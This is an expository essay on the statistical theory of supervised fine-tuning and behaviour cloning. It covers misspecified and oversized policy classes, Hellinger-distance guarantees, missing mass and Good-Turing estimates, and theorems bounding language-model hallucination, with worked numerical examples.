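# Why maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on demonstrations can fail when the policy class is misspecified or very large

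## Learning to answer questions from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on questions paired with example answers written by a person or another model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, describes SFT as the most common step immediately after pretraining, with uses ranging from specialised tasks to dialogue formatting and safety. Statisticians call the underlying method maximum likelihood estimation, and roboticists call it behaviour cloning when they use it to train machines on recordings of an expert at work.

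The theory behind the method is reassuring if the set of rules that training can choose from is small relative to the amount of data and contains the process that produced the answers. It is far from obvious that a language model meets either condition. A school problem is enough to introduce the terms needed to explain what goes wrong without them.

### One question, many solutions

A maths question can have millions of valid solutions, as Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, because approach, detail, word choice, spacing and punctuation can all vary. Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls, and two pupils are asked how many remain. One writes "6 × 12 = 72, and 72 − 50 = 22." The other reasons that 50 rolls make four full trays plus two, so the fifth tray still holds 10 and the sixth holds 12, which gives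 22. Both get full marks. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published 8,500 similar grade-school problems as GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Now suppose the training data contain only the first pupil's solution.

The question x is the problem, and the answer y is the whole written solution. A *policy* π assigns each question a probability distribution over answers, and π(y given x) is the probability that it answers x with y. A language model is a policy, and so is a pupil or a classroom of pupils treated as one source. The *demonstrator* is the policy whose answers make up the training data.

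The *policy class*, Π, is the set of policies from which training may choose. For a language model of fixed design, it has one member for each setting of the parameters. If the model has N parameters of 32 bits each, there are at most 2^(32N) settings. Joshi and colleagues use this count for models that score answers, and it works equally well for models that write them. With a billion parameters, the base-2 logarithm of the class size is therefore at most 32 billion. The standard guarantees depend on this logarithm rather than on the raw count.

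A class is *well-specified* if it contains the demonstrator and *misspecified* if it does not. Imitation learning theory usually assumes that the class is well-specified, an assumption called "realizability". *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt this for language models. A model of limited capacity may be unable to represent something as complex as all the text on the internet, and developers often train a weak model on the output of a strong one. Joshi and colleagues add that a class well-specified for school maths must capture how particular students write, which is much harder than capturing what makes a solution correct.

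What makes a solution correct is the job of the *reward*, r(x, y), a number between 0 and 1. In the baker's problem it is 1 for every correct solution and 0 for everything else. The *value* of a policy is the reward it earns on average:

V(π) = average over questions x of the sum over answers y of π(y given x) × r(x, y)

With right-or-wrong rewards, value is simply accuracy. The training data contain no rewards, only answers. (Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate model, a verifier, to judge candidate solutions, which amounts to learning an approximate reward. Plain SFT has no such component.)

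### The loss that fine-tuning minimises

Given m questions with one demonstrated answer each, the *maximum-likelihood estimate* (MLE) is the policy in Π that gives the whole set of answers the highest joint probability, in other words the largest product

π(y₁ given x₁) × π(y₂ given x₂) × … × π(yₘ given xₘ)

Several policies can tie for the maximum, which will matter later. Taking minus the logarithm of the likelihood turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum. The *log-loss* of a single answer is −log π(y given x), and an MLE is any policy that minimises the total log-loss over the demonstrations.

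Language models produce answers one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is then the probability of its first token given the question, times the probability of its second token given the question and the first token, and so on to the end. After taking logarithms,

−log π(y given x) = the sum over positions t of −log π(token t given x and the tokens before t)

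Next-token training on demonstrations is maximum likelihood over whole answers, because the log-losses of an answer's tokens add up to the log-loss of the answer. For example, if the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the answer has probability 0.36 and log-loss 1.02 (with natural logarithms, here and below), which is the sum of the token losses 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) make this observation in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, where each token is one action in a longer sequence. Joshi and colleagues instead treat the complete answer as a single action. The two descriptions agree for text, because nothing happens between tokens except that the latest one is added to the string.

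Real training code departs from the plain sum in small ways. The question's tokens serve as context and carry no loss. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) sums the loss over the answer tokens of each demonstration and then averages over demonstrations, so a long demonstration counts for more than a short one. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) gives the standard form as an average over all the answer tokens. Dividing the total by a fixed number does not change which policy minimizes the loss. Averaging within each answer does, because each token of a short answer then weighs more than each token of a long one, and the result is no longer exactly the MLE.

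The loss does not measure correctness. Suppose the demonstrator always gives answer A to some question. One policy gives A with probability 0.6 and another correct answer with probability 0.4. A second policy also gives A with probability 0.6, but gives a wrong answer with probability 0.4. Both have a log-loss of 0.51 on that question, although the first policy has a value of 1 and the second has a value of 0.6. The same problem occurs with single words. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of "calculate", which a writer can replace with "determine" without making the solution wrong. If the demonstration has "calculate", the loss penalises probability on "determine" as much as probability on an error.

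That paper goes further and argues that the update collapses the distribution at every position onto the demonstrated token, which is right for a context that appears in the data with only one continuation. When a context recurs with different continuations, the updates partly cancel, and the log-loss moves the model toward the demonstrator's frequencies. If "calculate" follows a given opening three times and "determine" once, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, provided the class allows it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide some direct evidence that language models move this way. They measured how often two independent responses to one prompt coincide, and in all their experiments more fine-tuning data moved the model's diversity toward that of the target distribution. However,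 two quite different distributions can have the same coincidence rate.

### Matching the distribution and matching the value

*Cloning* means matching the demonstrator's distribution over answers, not only its value. Suppose the baker's problem had just two possible answers, multiplying and counting trays, both correct. The demonstrator multiplies 90% of the time and counts trays 10%. A policy that always counts trays has value 1, the same as the demonstrator, but it imitates the demonstrator very poorly because it never multiplies.

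Conversely, a policy whose distribution is close to the demonstrator's must have nearly the same value, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Cloning is therefore sufficient for good answers but not necessary, and it can be impossible even where good answers are trivially easy. Joshi and colleagues prove this with a deliberately trivial case in which there are infinitely many questions, at least two possible answers, and every answer is correct. Any policy has perfect value without training data. Yet no amount of data lets a learner match an arbitrary demonstrator's distribution, because how the demonstrator answers the questions already seen gives no information about how it answers the rest.

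Joshi and colleagues argue firmly that developers should aim for value rather than cloning. Any one complete solution wins the medal at a mathematics olympiad, and where people disagree about the answer, they would rather the model set out its uncertainty than imitate the spread of opinion in some population. This seems right for question answering, but it is less convincing for a model that has to stand in for a sample of survey respondents, because that model is meant to reproduce the spread. Foster and colleagues also measure success by reward, but their guarantee relies on cloning the demonstrator and so requires the demonstrator to be in the policy class.

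### Measuring the distance between two policies

The theorems state their results in several different distances. Write p for the demonstrator's distribution over answers and q for the learned policy's.

- Total variation is half the sum of |p − q|, which equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event.
- Squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√p − √q)², and lies between 0 and 2.
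- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q).
- Chi-squared divergence is the sum of (p − q)²/q.

Let p give the two answers in the baker example probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and let q give them 0.5 each. Total variation is half of 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.4. The squared Hellinger distance is (0.949 − 0.707)² + (0.316 − 0.707)², about 0.21. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, about 0.37. Total variation never exceeds the Hellinger distance, which here is √0.21, or about 0.46. Joshi and colleagues use that inequality to turn a bound on the distance between distributions into a bound on value.

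With unlimited data, a policy's average log-loss equals the demonstrator's entropy (a measure of how varied its answers are) plus the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the policy. The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising the log-loss also minimises the KL divergence. But KL has no upper limit. Suppose the demonstrator counts trays once in a thousand times and the policy never does. Total variation and squared Hellinger distance are both about 0.001, and the policy loses no value. *Limit distribution theory for f-Divergences* (2022) sets out that KL and chi-squared from p to q are infinite whenever q rules out something p allows, so both are infinite here. In training, a single tray-counting demonstration would give the policy an infinite loss and eliminate it. Partly for this reason, Foster and colleagues state their guarantee in Hellinger distance, which stays bounded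 even when the log-loss is infinite.

### Two failures that both pass for overfitting

A model can fit its demonstrations as well as training allows and still answer new questions badly. Two separate mechanisms can cause this, and more data affects them differently, though people tend to call the failure overfitting in either case.

Maximum likelihood can fail because the demonstrations don't determine which policy to choose, and training picks a bad one. Suppose Π contains every possible policy, so that a demonstration constrains only the answer to its own question. Any policy that always gives the demonstrated answer to each training question then maximises the likelihood, whatever it does on other questions. One such policy solves new problems and another writes nonsense, but they have the same likelihood. In practice, something other than the likelihood decides between them, such as the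 pretrained starting point or the optimiser. This failure occurs in very large classes. In a small class, the policies that fit the training questions tend to agree on other questions too, or the data soon rule out those that don't.

The other mechanism needs no gap in the data. The policy in the class that fits best can be a bad one, even with unlimited demonstrations of every question. Take a single question with correct answers A and B, and a class of only two policies, neither of which is the demonstrator:

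| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of a wrong answer | Average log-loss | Squared Hellinger distance to demonstrator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Narrow policy | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Sloppy policy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.6 |

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects the sloppy policy, which is wrong 40% of the time, over the narrow policy, which is never wrong. The narrow policy gives B such a low probability that each appearance of B adds 9.2 units to its log-loss. More data does not help. With ten demonstrations, there is a 35% chance that B never appears and maximum likelihood selects the narrow policy, but with unlimited data that chance is zero. Checking held-out log-loss would not reveal the problem either, because training and test loss agree.

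This failure arises because the class is misspecified. If the class had included the demonstrator, maximum likelihood would have selected it, since its log-loss of 0.33 is lower than that of either policy. A class that nearly includes the demonstrator may still yield a good policy. In this example, however, the class contained a better policy that maximum likelihood did not select: the narrow policy, which was nearly five times closer to the demonstrator in squared Hellinger distance.

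Rohatgi and colleagues look for a guarantee that separates the two sources of error. It would bound the squared Hellinger distance between the learned policy and the demonstrator by a multiple of the distance that the best policy in the class achieves, plus a statistical term that vanishes as demonstrations accumulate. The statistical term shrinks slowly when the class is very large. If the class is misspecified, the first term remains no matter how many demonstrations there are, and a larger multiple allows a larger error.

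*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Ma, 2025), the slides of a talk on his joint work with Joshi and colleagues, describes both failures in a setting where the learner knows only a short list of candidate rewards. A class containing every policy that is always correct under some candidate is too large, and Ma uses the word "overfits" only for this case. The class is small if it has one policy per candidate, spreading probability evenly over the answers that candidate accepts, but it then excludes a demonstrator with any preference among correct answers.

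## When maximum likelihood is guaranteed to work

With enough data, neither failure can occur if three conditions hold:

- The policy class Π is finite.
- Π contains the demonstrator.
- The training questions are independent draws from the distribution that also supplies the test questions, and the demonstrator answers each one independently of the rest.

Take m demonstrations and a small failure probability δ. Joshi and colleagues, building on Foster and colleagues, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies

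D² ≤ 6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the MLE and the demonstrator, averaged over questions, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class.

The bound does not depend on how many answers a question has or how small a probability a policy may give to an answer. It also does not depend on the reward, so training does not require knowing the reward.

### Why the guarantee holds

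Foster and colleagues state a slightly sharper bound for this case, D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/m, which has a short proof. The constant 6 comes from a more general theorem that also covers infinite classes and imperfect optimisation. The proof uses the fact that a policy far from the demonstrator is unlikely to fit the training data as well as the demonstrator does, and a small class contains few policies that could do so by chance.

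Pick any policy π in the class and write π* for the demonstrator. On one demonstration, the likelihood ratio is π(y given x) / π*(y given x). Its average over demonstrations is no use for telling policies apart. The demonstrator's probabilities cancel, which leaves a sum of π's own probabilities, and that sum is 1 for good and bad policies alike (or less, if π gives some probability to answers that the demonstrator never gives). The square root of the ratio is more informative:

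average of √(π/π*) = sum over answers of √(π × π*) = 1 − D²/2

The last step follows from expanding the square in the definition of D². Each term (√p − √q)² equals p + q − 2√(pq), and the probabilities p and q each sum to 1. With more than one question, both sides are averages over questions.

The demonstrations are independent, so the average for the whole training set is the product of m such factors, (1 − D²/2)^m, which is at most exp(−mD²/2). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average a is at least 1 with probability at most a. The policy π fits the data at least as well as the demonstrator exactly when the likelihood ratio for the whole training set, and therefore its square root, is at least 1. This happens with probability at most exp(−mD²/2).

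In the baker example, the policy that multiplied half the time had a D² of about 0.21. The upper limit on its chance of fitting as well as the demonstrator is multiplied by 0.894 with each demonstration. That chance is at most 11% after 20 demonstrations of that problem and below 0.4% after 50.

We call a policy "far" if its D² exceeds 2 log(|Π|/δ)/m. By the calculation above, any given far policy has a chance below δ/|Π| of matching or exceeding the demonstrator's likelihood on the training data. There are at most |Π| far policies, so adding up these chances (a union bound) shows that the chance of any of them doing so is below δ. But the MLE always does at least as well as the demonstrator on the training data, because the demonstrator is in Π. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the MLE's D² is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/m.

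The argument does not require test questions to have appeared in training. A policy far from the demonstrator differs from it substantially when averaged over questions, so a large enough random sample of questions will probably reveal the difference.

The proof uses each condition. The union bound requires a finite class, the comparison with the demonstrator requires the class to contain the demonstrator, and the multiplication step requires the demonstrations to be independent. If a developer collects 1,000 problems and rewords each of them ten times, the resulting 10,000 demonstrations are not independent, so the theorem does not justify setting m to 10,000.

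The requirement that training and test questions come from the same distribution is easier to overlook because it appears only in the averaging in D². Suppose fraction problems make up 1% of the training questions and half of the test questions. A policy that gets every fraction problem wrong and copies a perfect demonstrator on all other problems has a D² of only 0.02 on the training distribution, but it gets half the test questions wrong.

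### From distance to value

A small D² is useful only if it bounds the loss of value, which is the demonstrator's value minus the learned policy's. How tight the bound is depends on whether the demonstrator makes mistakes.

If the demonstrator is always right, the loss of value is at most D². With right-or-wrong rewards, the demonstrator gives every wrong answer probability 0. If the learned policy gives a wrong answer probability q, that answer contributes (√0 − √q)² = q to D². These contributions add up to the learned policy's error rate, which is also its loss of value. The other terms in D² cannot be negative, so D² is at least as large as the loss. For the sloppy policy in the earlier table, wrong answers contributed 0.40 of the D² of 0.46. Joshi and colleagues prove the same limit for graded rewards whenever the demonstrator always gives one of the best available answers.

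When the demonstrator makes mistakes, the general limit on the loss of value is D, because the loss cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is at most D. This is a weaker guarantee than D², since D is larger than D² whenever D is below 1.

The loss of value can be much larger than D², so the weaker limit is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose the demonstrator answers a question correctly 50% of the time and the learned policy does so 45% of the time. Then D² is 0.0025 and D is 0.050. The loss of value is 0.05, which is twenty times D² and almost exactly D. When both policies make errors, a shift of a few percentage points changes the distribution very little and is hard to detect from samples.

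D² shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so when the demonstrator is always correct, the loss of value does too. The general guarantee shrinks like 1/√m, and Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate in general. They construct a task with only two candidate policies in which any learner, even one that can query the demonstrator during training, falls short by an amount of order 1/√m with probability at least 1/8.

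The slow term in Joshi and colleagues' bound shrinks as the demonstrator improves. It is of order √(Δ log(|Π|/δ)/m), where Δ is the demonstrator's average shortfall from the best available answer, so it is ten times smaller for a demonstrator that errs 1% of the time than in the worst case. Foster and colleagues also obtain the fast rate for a demonstrator that always gives the same answer to the same question, however bad that answer is. Any departure from that answer by the learned policy contributes its full probability to D², just as a wrong answer does when the demonstrator is perfect.

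### Numbers for a small class and a large one

For a class of a million policies, with 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, 2|Π|/δ is 40 million, its logarithm is 17.5, and the bound on D² is 6 × 17.5 / 10,000, or 0.0105. If the demonstrator is always right, the learned policy is right at least 98.9% of the time. If the demonstrator is right 80% of the time, the learned policy is guaranteed to be right only about 70% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, also with δ = 0.05.

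| Policy class | Demonstrations | Limit on loss of value, demonstrator always right | Limit on loss of value, any demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ policies | 10,000 | 0.0105 | 0.10 |
| 10¹² policies | 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.14 |
| 10⁶ policies | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 7 billion 32-bit parameters | 1,000,000 | about 930,000 | about 970 |

Making the class a million times larger less than doubles the first limit, because the limit depends on the class size only through its logarithm. The number of demonstrations matters much more, especially when the demonstrator is imperfect. A guarantee of 0.01 takes about 10,500 demonstrations if the demonstrator is always right and about 1.05 million if it is sometimes wrong.

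The last row roughly corresponds to a modest language model. Seven billion 32-bit parameters come to 224 billion bits, so log |Π| is 224 billion × 0.693, or about 155 billion. With a million demonstrations, the limit on lost value is six times that divided by a million, or about 930,000. A policy can lose at most 1 unit of value, so this limit is uninformative. Lowering it to 1 would require about 930 billion demonstrations, and a policy that is always wrong would still satisfy it.

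Better constants do not help much. The sharper bound from the proof above gives about 310,000 instead of 930,000. With a million perfect demonstrations, the looser bound guarantees 99% accuracy only for a class of up to about 2,400 bits, or 75 parameters. The sharper bound raises that limit to about 225 parameters.

The finite-class theorem gives an upper limit on the error, and when the limit is this loose, the fine-tuned model may do well or badly. So nobody can justify fine-tuning a model of this size by citing the theorem and counting parameters.

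### Infinite classes and effective size

If the parameters are real numbers, the class is infinite and the bound becomes infinite as well. The standard repair is to count groups of nearly identical policies instead of individual ones. An ε-cover of Π is a set of policies such that every π in Π has a neighbour π′ in the set with

log(π(y given x) / π′(y given x)) ≤ ε for every question x and answer y

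The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest such set. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 6 log(2N(ε)/δ) / m + 4ε

for whichever ε gives the smallest right-hand side. A finer cover reduces the second term and raises the first. The full theorem has two more terms. One allows for misspecification and is zero when the class contains the demonstrator. The other is twice the amount by which training falls short of the best average log-likelihood per demonstration, so the guarantee survives if the optimiser stops slightly early. (Joshi and colleagues found a few typographical slips in the proof, but they do not affect the result.)

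Suppose each policy multiplies with a fixed probability θ between 0.1 and 0.9 and counts trays otherwise. There are infinitely many such policies, one for each θ, but with ε = 0.0001, a grid of about 22,000 values of θ covers them. For 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.0082 and the second is 0.0004, for a total of 0.0086. An infinite class with one adjustable number is therefore no harder to learn than a finite class of modest size.

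When a policy class has d adjustable parameters, its covering number typically grows like (1/ε)^d, so the logarithm grows like d × log(1/ε). Rohatgi and colleagues use this to analyse a simplified language model in which training adjusts only d weights on top of the network's frozen internal features. If the class contains the demonstrator, D² is of order d/m, up to logarithmic factors, and a standard gradient method finds a suitable policy in reasonable computing time. With 4,000 trained weights and a million demonstrations, d/m is 0.004.

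Covering numbers handle infinite precision, but the calculation still fails for seven billion parameters if each one counts as a separate adjustable number. Even if each added only 1 to the logarithm, the first term would be about 42,000.

The parameter count overstates the effective size of a pretrained model's class at least somewhat, because many parameter settings produce the same policy. For instance, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. But such swaps reduce log |Π| very little, by about 3 million out of 155 billion in a network with 32 layers of 11,000 interchangeable units each.

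The more serious part of the reply is that fine-tuning starts from a good model and changes it only slightly, so most of the class is irrelevant. The proof above can accommodate this idea. Before seeing the demonstrations, give each policy a weight w(π), with weights that sum to at most 1, and replace the equal shares δ/|Π| in the union bound with δ × w(π). The bound for the MLE then becomes

D² ≤ 2 log(1/(δ × w(MLE))) / m

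A policy that differs from the pretrained model by a k-bit edit can have weight 2^(−k), which contributes 0.693k to the logarithm no matter how many parameters the model has. With a million perfect demonstrations, the edit can be at most about 7,200 bits (900 bytes) for 99% accuracy, or about 9 kilobytes for 90% accuracy.

This argument shows only what would be sufficient, and two difficulties remain. Maximum likelihood does not favor short edits, so something else about training must keep them short. And if the developer enforces short edits by restricting the class to policies near the pretrained model, the class may no longer contain the demonstrator. The theorem needs the class to be small and to contain the demonstrator, and shrinking the class makes the second condition harder to meet.

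### Long answers

The proof treated a whole answer as a single draw, not as a sequence of tokens. This matters because researchers have long worried that when a model generates one token at a time, an early mistake puts it in a context it has not seen, where it makes further mistakes. If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each token, it has a 39% chance of making at least one error in 500 tokens. Earlier theory, which Foster and colleagues trace to Ross and Bagnell (2010), bounded the error rate per step and then multiplied by the number of steps.

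Foster and colleagues show that the extra factor is unnecessary for log-loss when the class contains the demonstrator. The distance between whole answers already includes the 39%, so it needn't be multiplied by length again. If the total reward for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the class does not have to grow with the answer's length, the guarantee has no explicit dependence on length. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use the same parameters at every position, so a longer answer doesn't add parameters. If a model had separate parameters for each position, log |Π| would be proportional to length, and the guarantee would depend on length again.

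Log-loss also tolerates imperfect training, regardless of answer length. Falling short of the best average log-likelihood by 0.01 per demonstration adds at most 0.02 to the bound on D². Foster and colleagues show that with a loss that counts wrong steps, a similar shortfall can increase the error by an amount proportional to length.

They tested the prediction by training a network to imitate another network with the same architecture, which ensures that the class contains the demonstrator. They varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps in two of the tasks, making a simulated stick figure walk and playing the Atari game Beamrider. As episodes got longer, the gap between the demonstrator's reward and the imitator's stayed about the same for walking and shrank slightly for Beamrider. In one training run on the walking task, they estimated the Hellinger distance directly and found that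 it predicted the imitator's reward well, which supports using it as the measure of success.

In their language task, by contrast, the imitator did worse as the required completion grew longer, with the number of demonstrations held fixed. The demonstrator was a small transformer trained to complete strings of three kinds of bracket so that every bracket closed in the right order, and the imitator was a second transformer of the same design trained on the demonstrator's output. Foster and colleagues attribute this decline to the task becoming harder, so that the demonstrator needs a more complex policy. As evidence, they report that a measure based on the size of the demonstrator's weights also rose with length.

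This explanation is plausible, but it relies on effective size rather than parameter count. The transformer had the same design at every length, so a bound based on parameter count is the same throughout and cannot explain the decline. The experiment is consistent with the theorem, because an upper bound does not require performance to be equal at all lengths. Even when the bound has no explicit dependence on length, longer answers can be harder to learn if they call for a more complicated policy. Foster and colleagues conclude that the compounding errors people see in practice probably come from difficulty in making D² small, through the architecture, the data or the optimiser, and not from next-token prediction itself. That conclusion assumes that the class contains the demonstrator. Without this assumption, the error can again depend explicitly on length.

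## Missing mass and the questions that training never shows

When the policy class contains every possible policy, how well a learner can do depends on how often test questions repeat training questions. *Missing mass* is the probability that a new question, drawn from the same distribution as the training questions, did not appear among them.

Write p(x) for the probability of drawing question x. After m demonstrations,

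M = sum of p(x) over all questions x that are absent from the training data

M depends on which questions happened to come up, so it is a random quantity, but its average is easy to derive. A question with probability p escapes one draw with probability 1 − p, and it escapes m independent draws with probability (1 − p)^m. If it escapes, it adds p to the missing mass. The expected missing mass is therefore

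E[M] = sum over all questions of p(1 − p)^m

### How fast missing mass shrinks

With q equally likely questions, the sum simplifies to (1 − 1/q)^m, which is close to exp(−m/q). If q is a million, the expected missing mass is 0.99 after 10,000 demonstrations. It is still 0.37 after a million, because some questions have come up several times and others never. Reaching 0.01 takes about 4.6 million demonstrations.

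Some real questions are more likely than others. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few are very common and many are rare. If the probability of each of the million questions is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the most common question accounts for 7% of draws.

| Demonstrations | Expected missing mass, equally likely questions | Expected missing mass, heavy-tailed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
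| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.026 |

The heavy tail helps at first because a small sample already covers the common questions, but after ten million demonstrations, the heavy-tailed distribution has more than 500 times as much missing mass as the uniform one.

### Estimating missing mass from the training data

A developer doesn't know p(x) and so cannot evaluate the sum. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing, needs only the training data:

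estimated missing mass = number of questions that appear exactly once / m

Say a developer collects 10,000 questions from users. Among them, 6,000 questions appear once, 1,000 appear twice and 500 appear four times. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6.

The estimate works because each demonstration's question can be treated as a test question for the other 9,999 demonstrations. It is new to them only if it appears exactly once in the data, which is true of 60% of the demonstrations. Training and test questions come from the same distribution, so about 60% of test questions should be new as well. On average, the estimate equals the expected missing mass after m − 1 demonstrations, which exceeds the expected missing mass after m demonstrations by at most 1/m.

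The denominator is the number of demonstrations, not the number of distinct questions (7,500 in the example), and the two can give very different fractions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, remark that in heavy-tailed data a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, even as the data set grows. In the heavy-tailed example above, a million demonstrations would cover about 217,000 distinct questions, 69% of which would appear only once. The questions that appear once would make up only 15% of the demonstrations, and the missing mass would be 0.15.

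The missing mass M stays close to its average whatever the distribution. Summarizing earlier results by McAllester, Ortiz and others, Kalai and Vempala state that after m demonstrations, the probability that M exceeds its average by ε or more is at most exp(−ε²m). The same bound applies to the probability that M falls below its average by ε or more. With 10,000 demonstrations, M is within 0.02 of its average with probability at least 95%. The Good-Turing estimate is slightly less reliable because the count of single appearances also varies. It is within 3√(log(4/δ)/m) of the true missing mass with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.063 after 10,000 demonstrations and 0.0063 after a million. The developer above can therefore be fairly confident that the missing mass is between 0.54 and 0.66.

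These guarantees assume independent draws. Developers often remove duplicates before training, so every question appears exactly once. The estimate then becomes 1 even if the original missing mass was small, so the count has to come from the data before deduplication.

### From missing mass to lost value

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses missing mass to bound the error of behaviour cloning. The learner has m demonstrations of complete episodes. Each episode lasts H steps, with S possible states and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose first that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Behaviour cloning copies that action wherever a demonstration shows it and acts arbitrarily elsewhere, so it can depart from the demonstrator only in a state that no demonstration visited at that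 step. The missing mass for a step is the probability that the demonstrator would be in such a state at that step.

For any p, the term p(1 − p)^m is at most 4/(9m), so the expected missing mass over S states is at most 4S/(9m) for any distribution over states. For a million questions and a million demonstrations, the bound is 0.44, compared with 0.37 and 0.15 in the table. The learner may go wrong at any of H steps and lose all the remaining reward, up to H, so the expected loss of value is at most of order SH²/m. If each state is a question and a whole answer counts as one action, H is 1 and the rate is S/m.

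For a demonstrator that varies its actions, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a rate of SH² log(m)/m for a learner that reproduces the observed action frequencies in visited states. Minimising log-loss produces this learner when the class contains every policy. The result is compatible with Foster and colleagues' proof that an imperfect demonstrator forces an error of order 1/√m, because Rajaraman and colleagues average the loss over possible training sets. If a demonstrator is right half the time, one training set may show it right 45% of the time and another 55%. A learner that copies these frequencies does worse than the demonstrator in the first case and better in the second, so its loss relative to the demonstrator averages zero. Foster and colleagues show that the unlucky case is common, so a developer who trains only once should expect the slower 1/√m rate to matter.

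No learner can improve on SH²/m by more than a constant factor in every task, even if it can query the demonstrator during training. The compounding comes partly from uncertainty about how actions change the state, but language models don't face that uncertainty. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a smaller lower bound, of order SH/m, for a learner that knows how actions change the state. Their example is a task in which the learner stays in its starting state for the whole episode. If no demonstration began in that state, the learner has nothing to copy and can lose nearly all the reward. A learner has the same problem with an unseen question if other questions give no clue to the answer.

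The bound depends mostly on the assumption that there are finitely many states with no shared structure, so that seeing the right action in one state gives no information about any other. This is true for a lookup table, but the bound may be far too pessimistic for a learner that can generalise.

### Facts that appear only once

Some questions really do lack shared structure. One person's birthday says nothing about another's. Kalai and Vempala use such facts to derive a lower limit on hallucination, meaning the generation of plausible falsehoods. Their theorem concerns a model that generates text without a prompt, and it has these premises:

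- Each training document is an independent draw and contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary claim such as who ate what for lunch, where and when. Every claim in the training data is true.
- False factoids greatly outnumber true ones. Call the ratio of true to false ones r.
- After training, all factoids absent from the data are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in new text.

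The limit also depends on *calibration*. Group together the factoids that a model generates with equal probability. The model is calibrated if, in each group, that probability equals the average probability of those factoids in real text. Miscalibration is the total variation distance from this ideal. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen once)/m − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 log(6/δ)/m)

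For example, suppose there are a million training documents, 20% of them contain a fact that appears nowhere else, and there are a million falsehoods for every truth. With δ = 0.01, the last two terms come to 0.0003 and 0.0062. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate in at least 19% of its output.

The proof starts from the missing mass M, the share of new text that states facts absent from training. A calibrated model must assign a total probability of about M to unseen factoids. Almost all of these are false, and the training data doesn't identify the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The Good-Turing estimate then replaces M with a count from the data. A model that only repeats training facts never hallucinates, but it assigns all its probability to facts that make up only 1 − M of new text. Its miscalibration is therefore at least M, which cancels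 the first term of the bound. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the fraction of facts seen once, so the lower bound cannot be made much larger in general.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts and to the answer "I don't know". Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all other prompts. A training response gives either that answer or "I don't know". The *singleton rate* is the number of prompts that receive a real answer exactly once, divided by m. If every prompt has at least E possible wrong answers, then with probability at least 99%

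error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 log m)/√m − miscalibration

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a data set in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so that a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower this bound. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/E is about 0.005. With perfect calibration, the bound is 18% for 100 million training examples but only 8% for a million. With fewer than about 300,000 it guarantees nothing, and many fine-tuning sets are smaller than that. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient, calibrated method whose error rate is at most the singleton rate plus 13/√m. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated learner can guarantee when the training set is large.

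### Objections to the hallucination theorems

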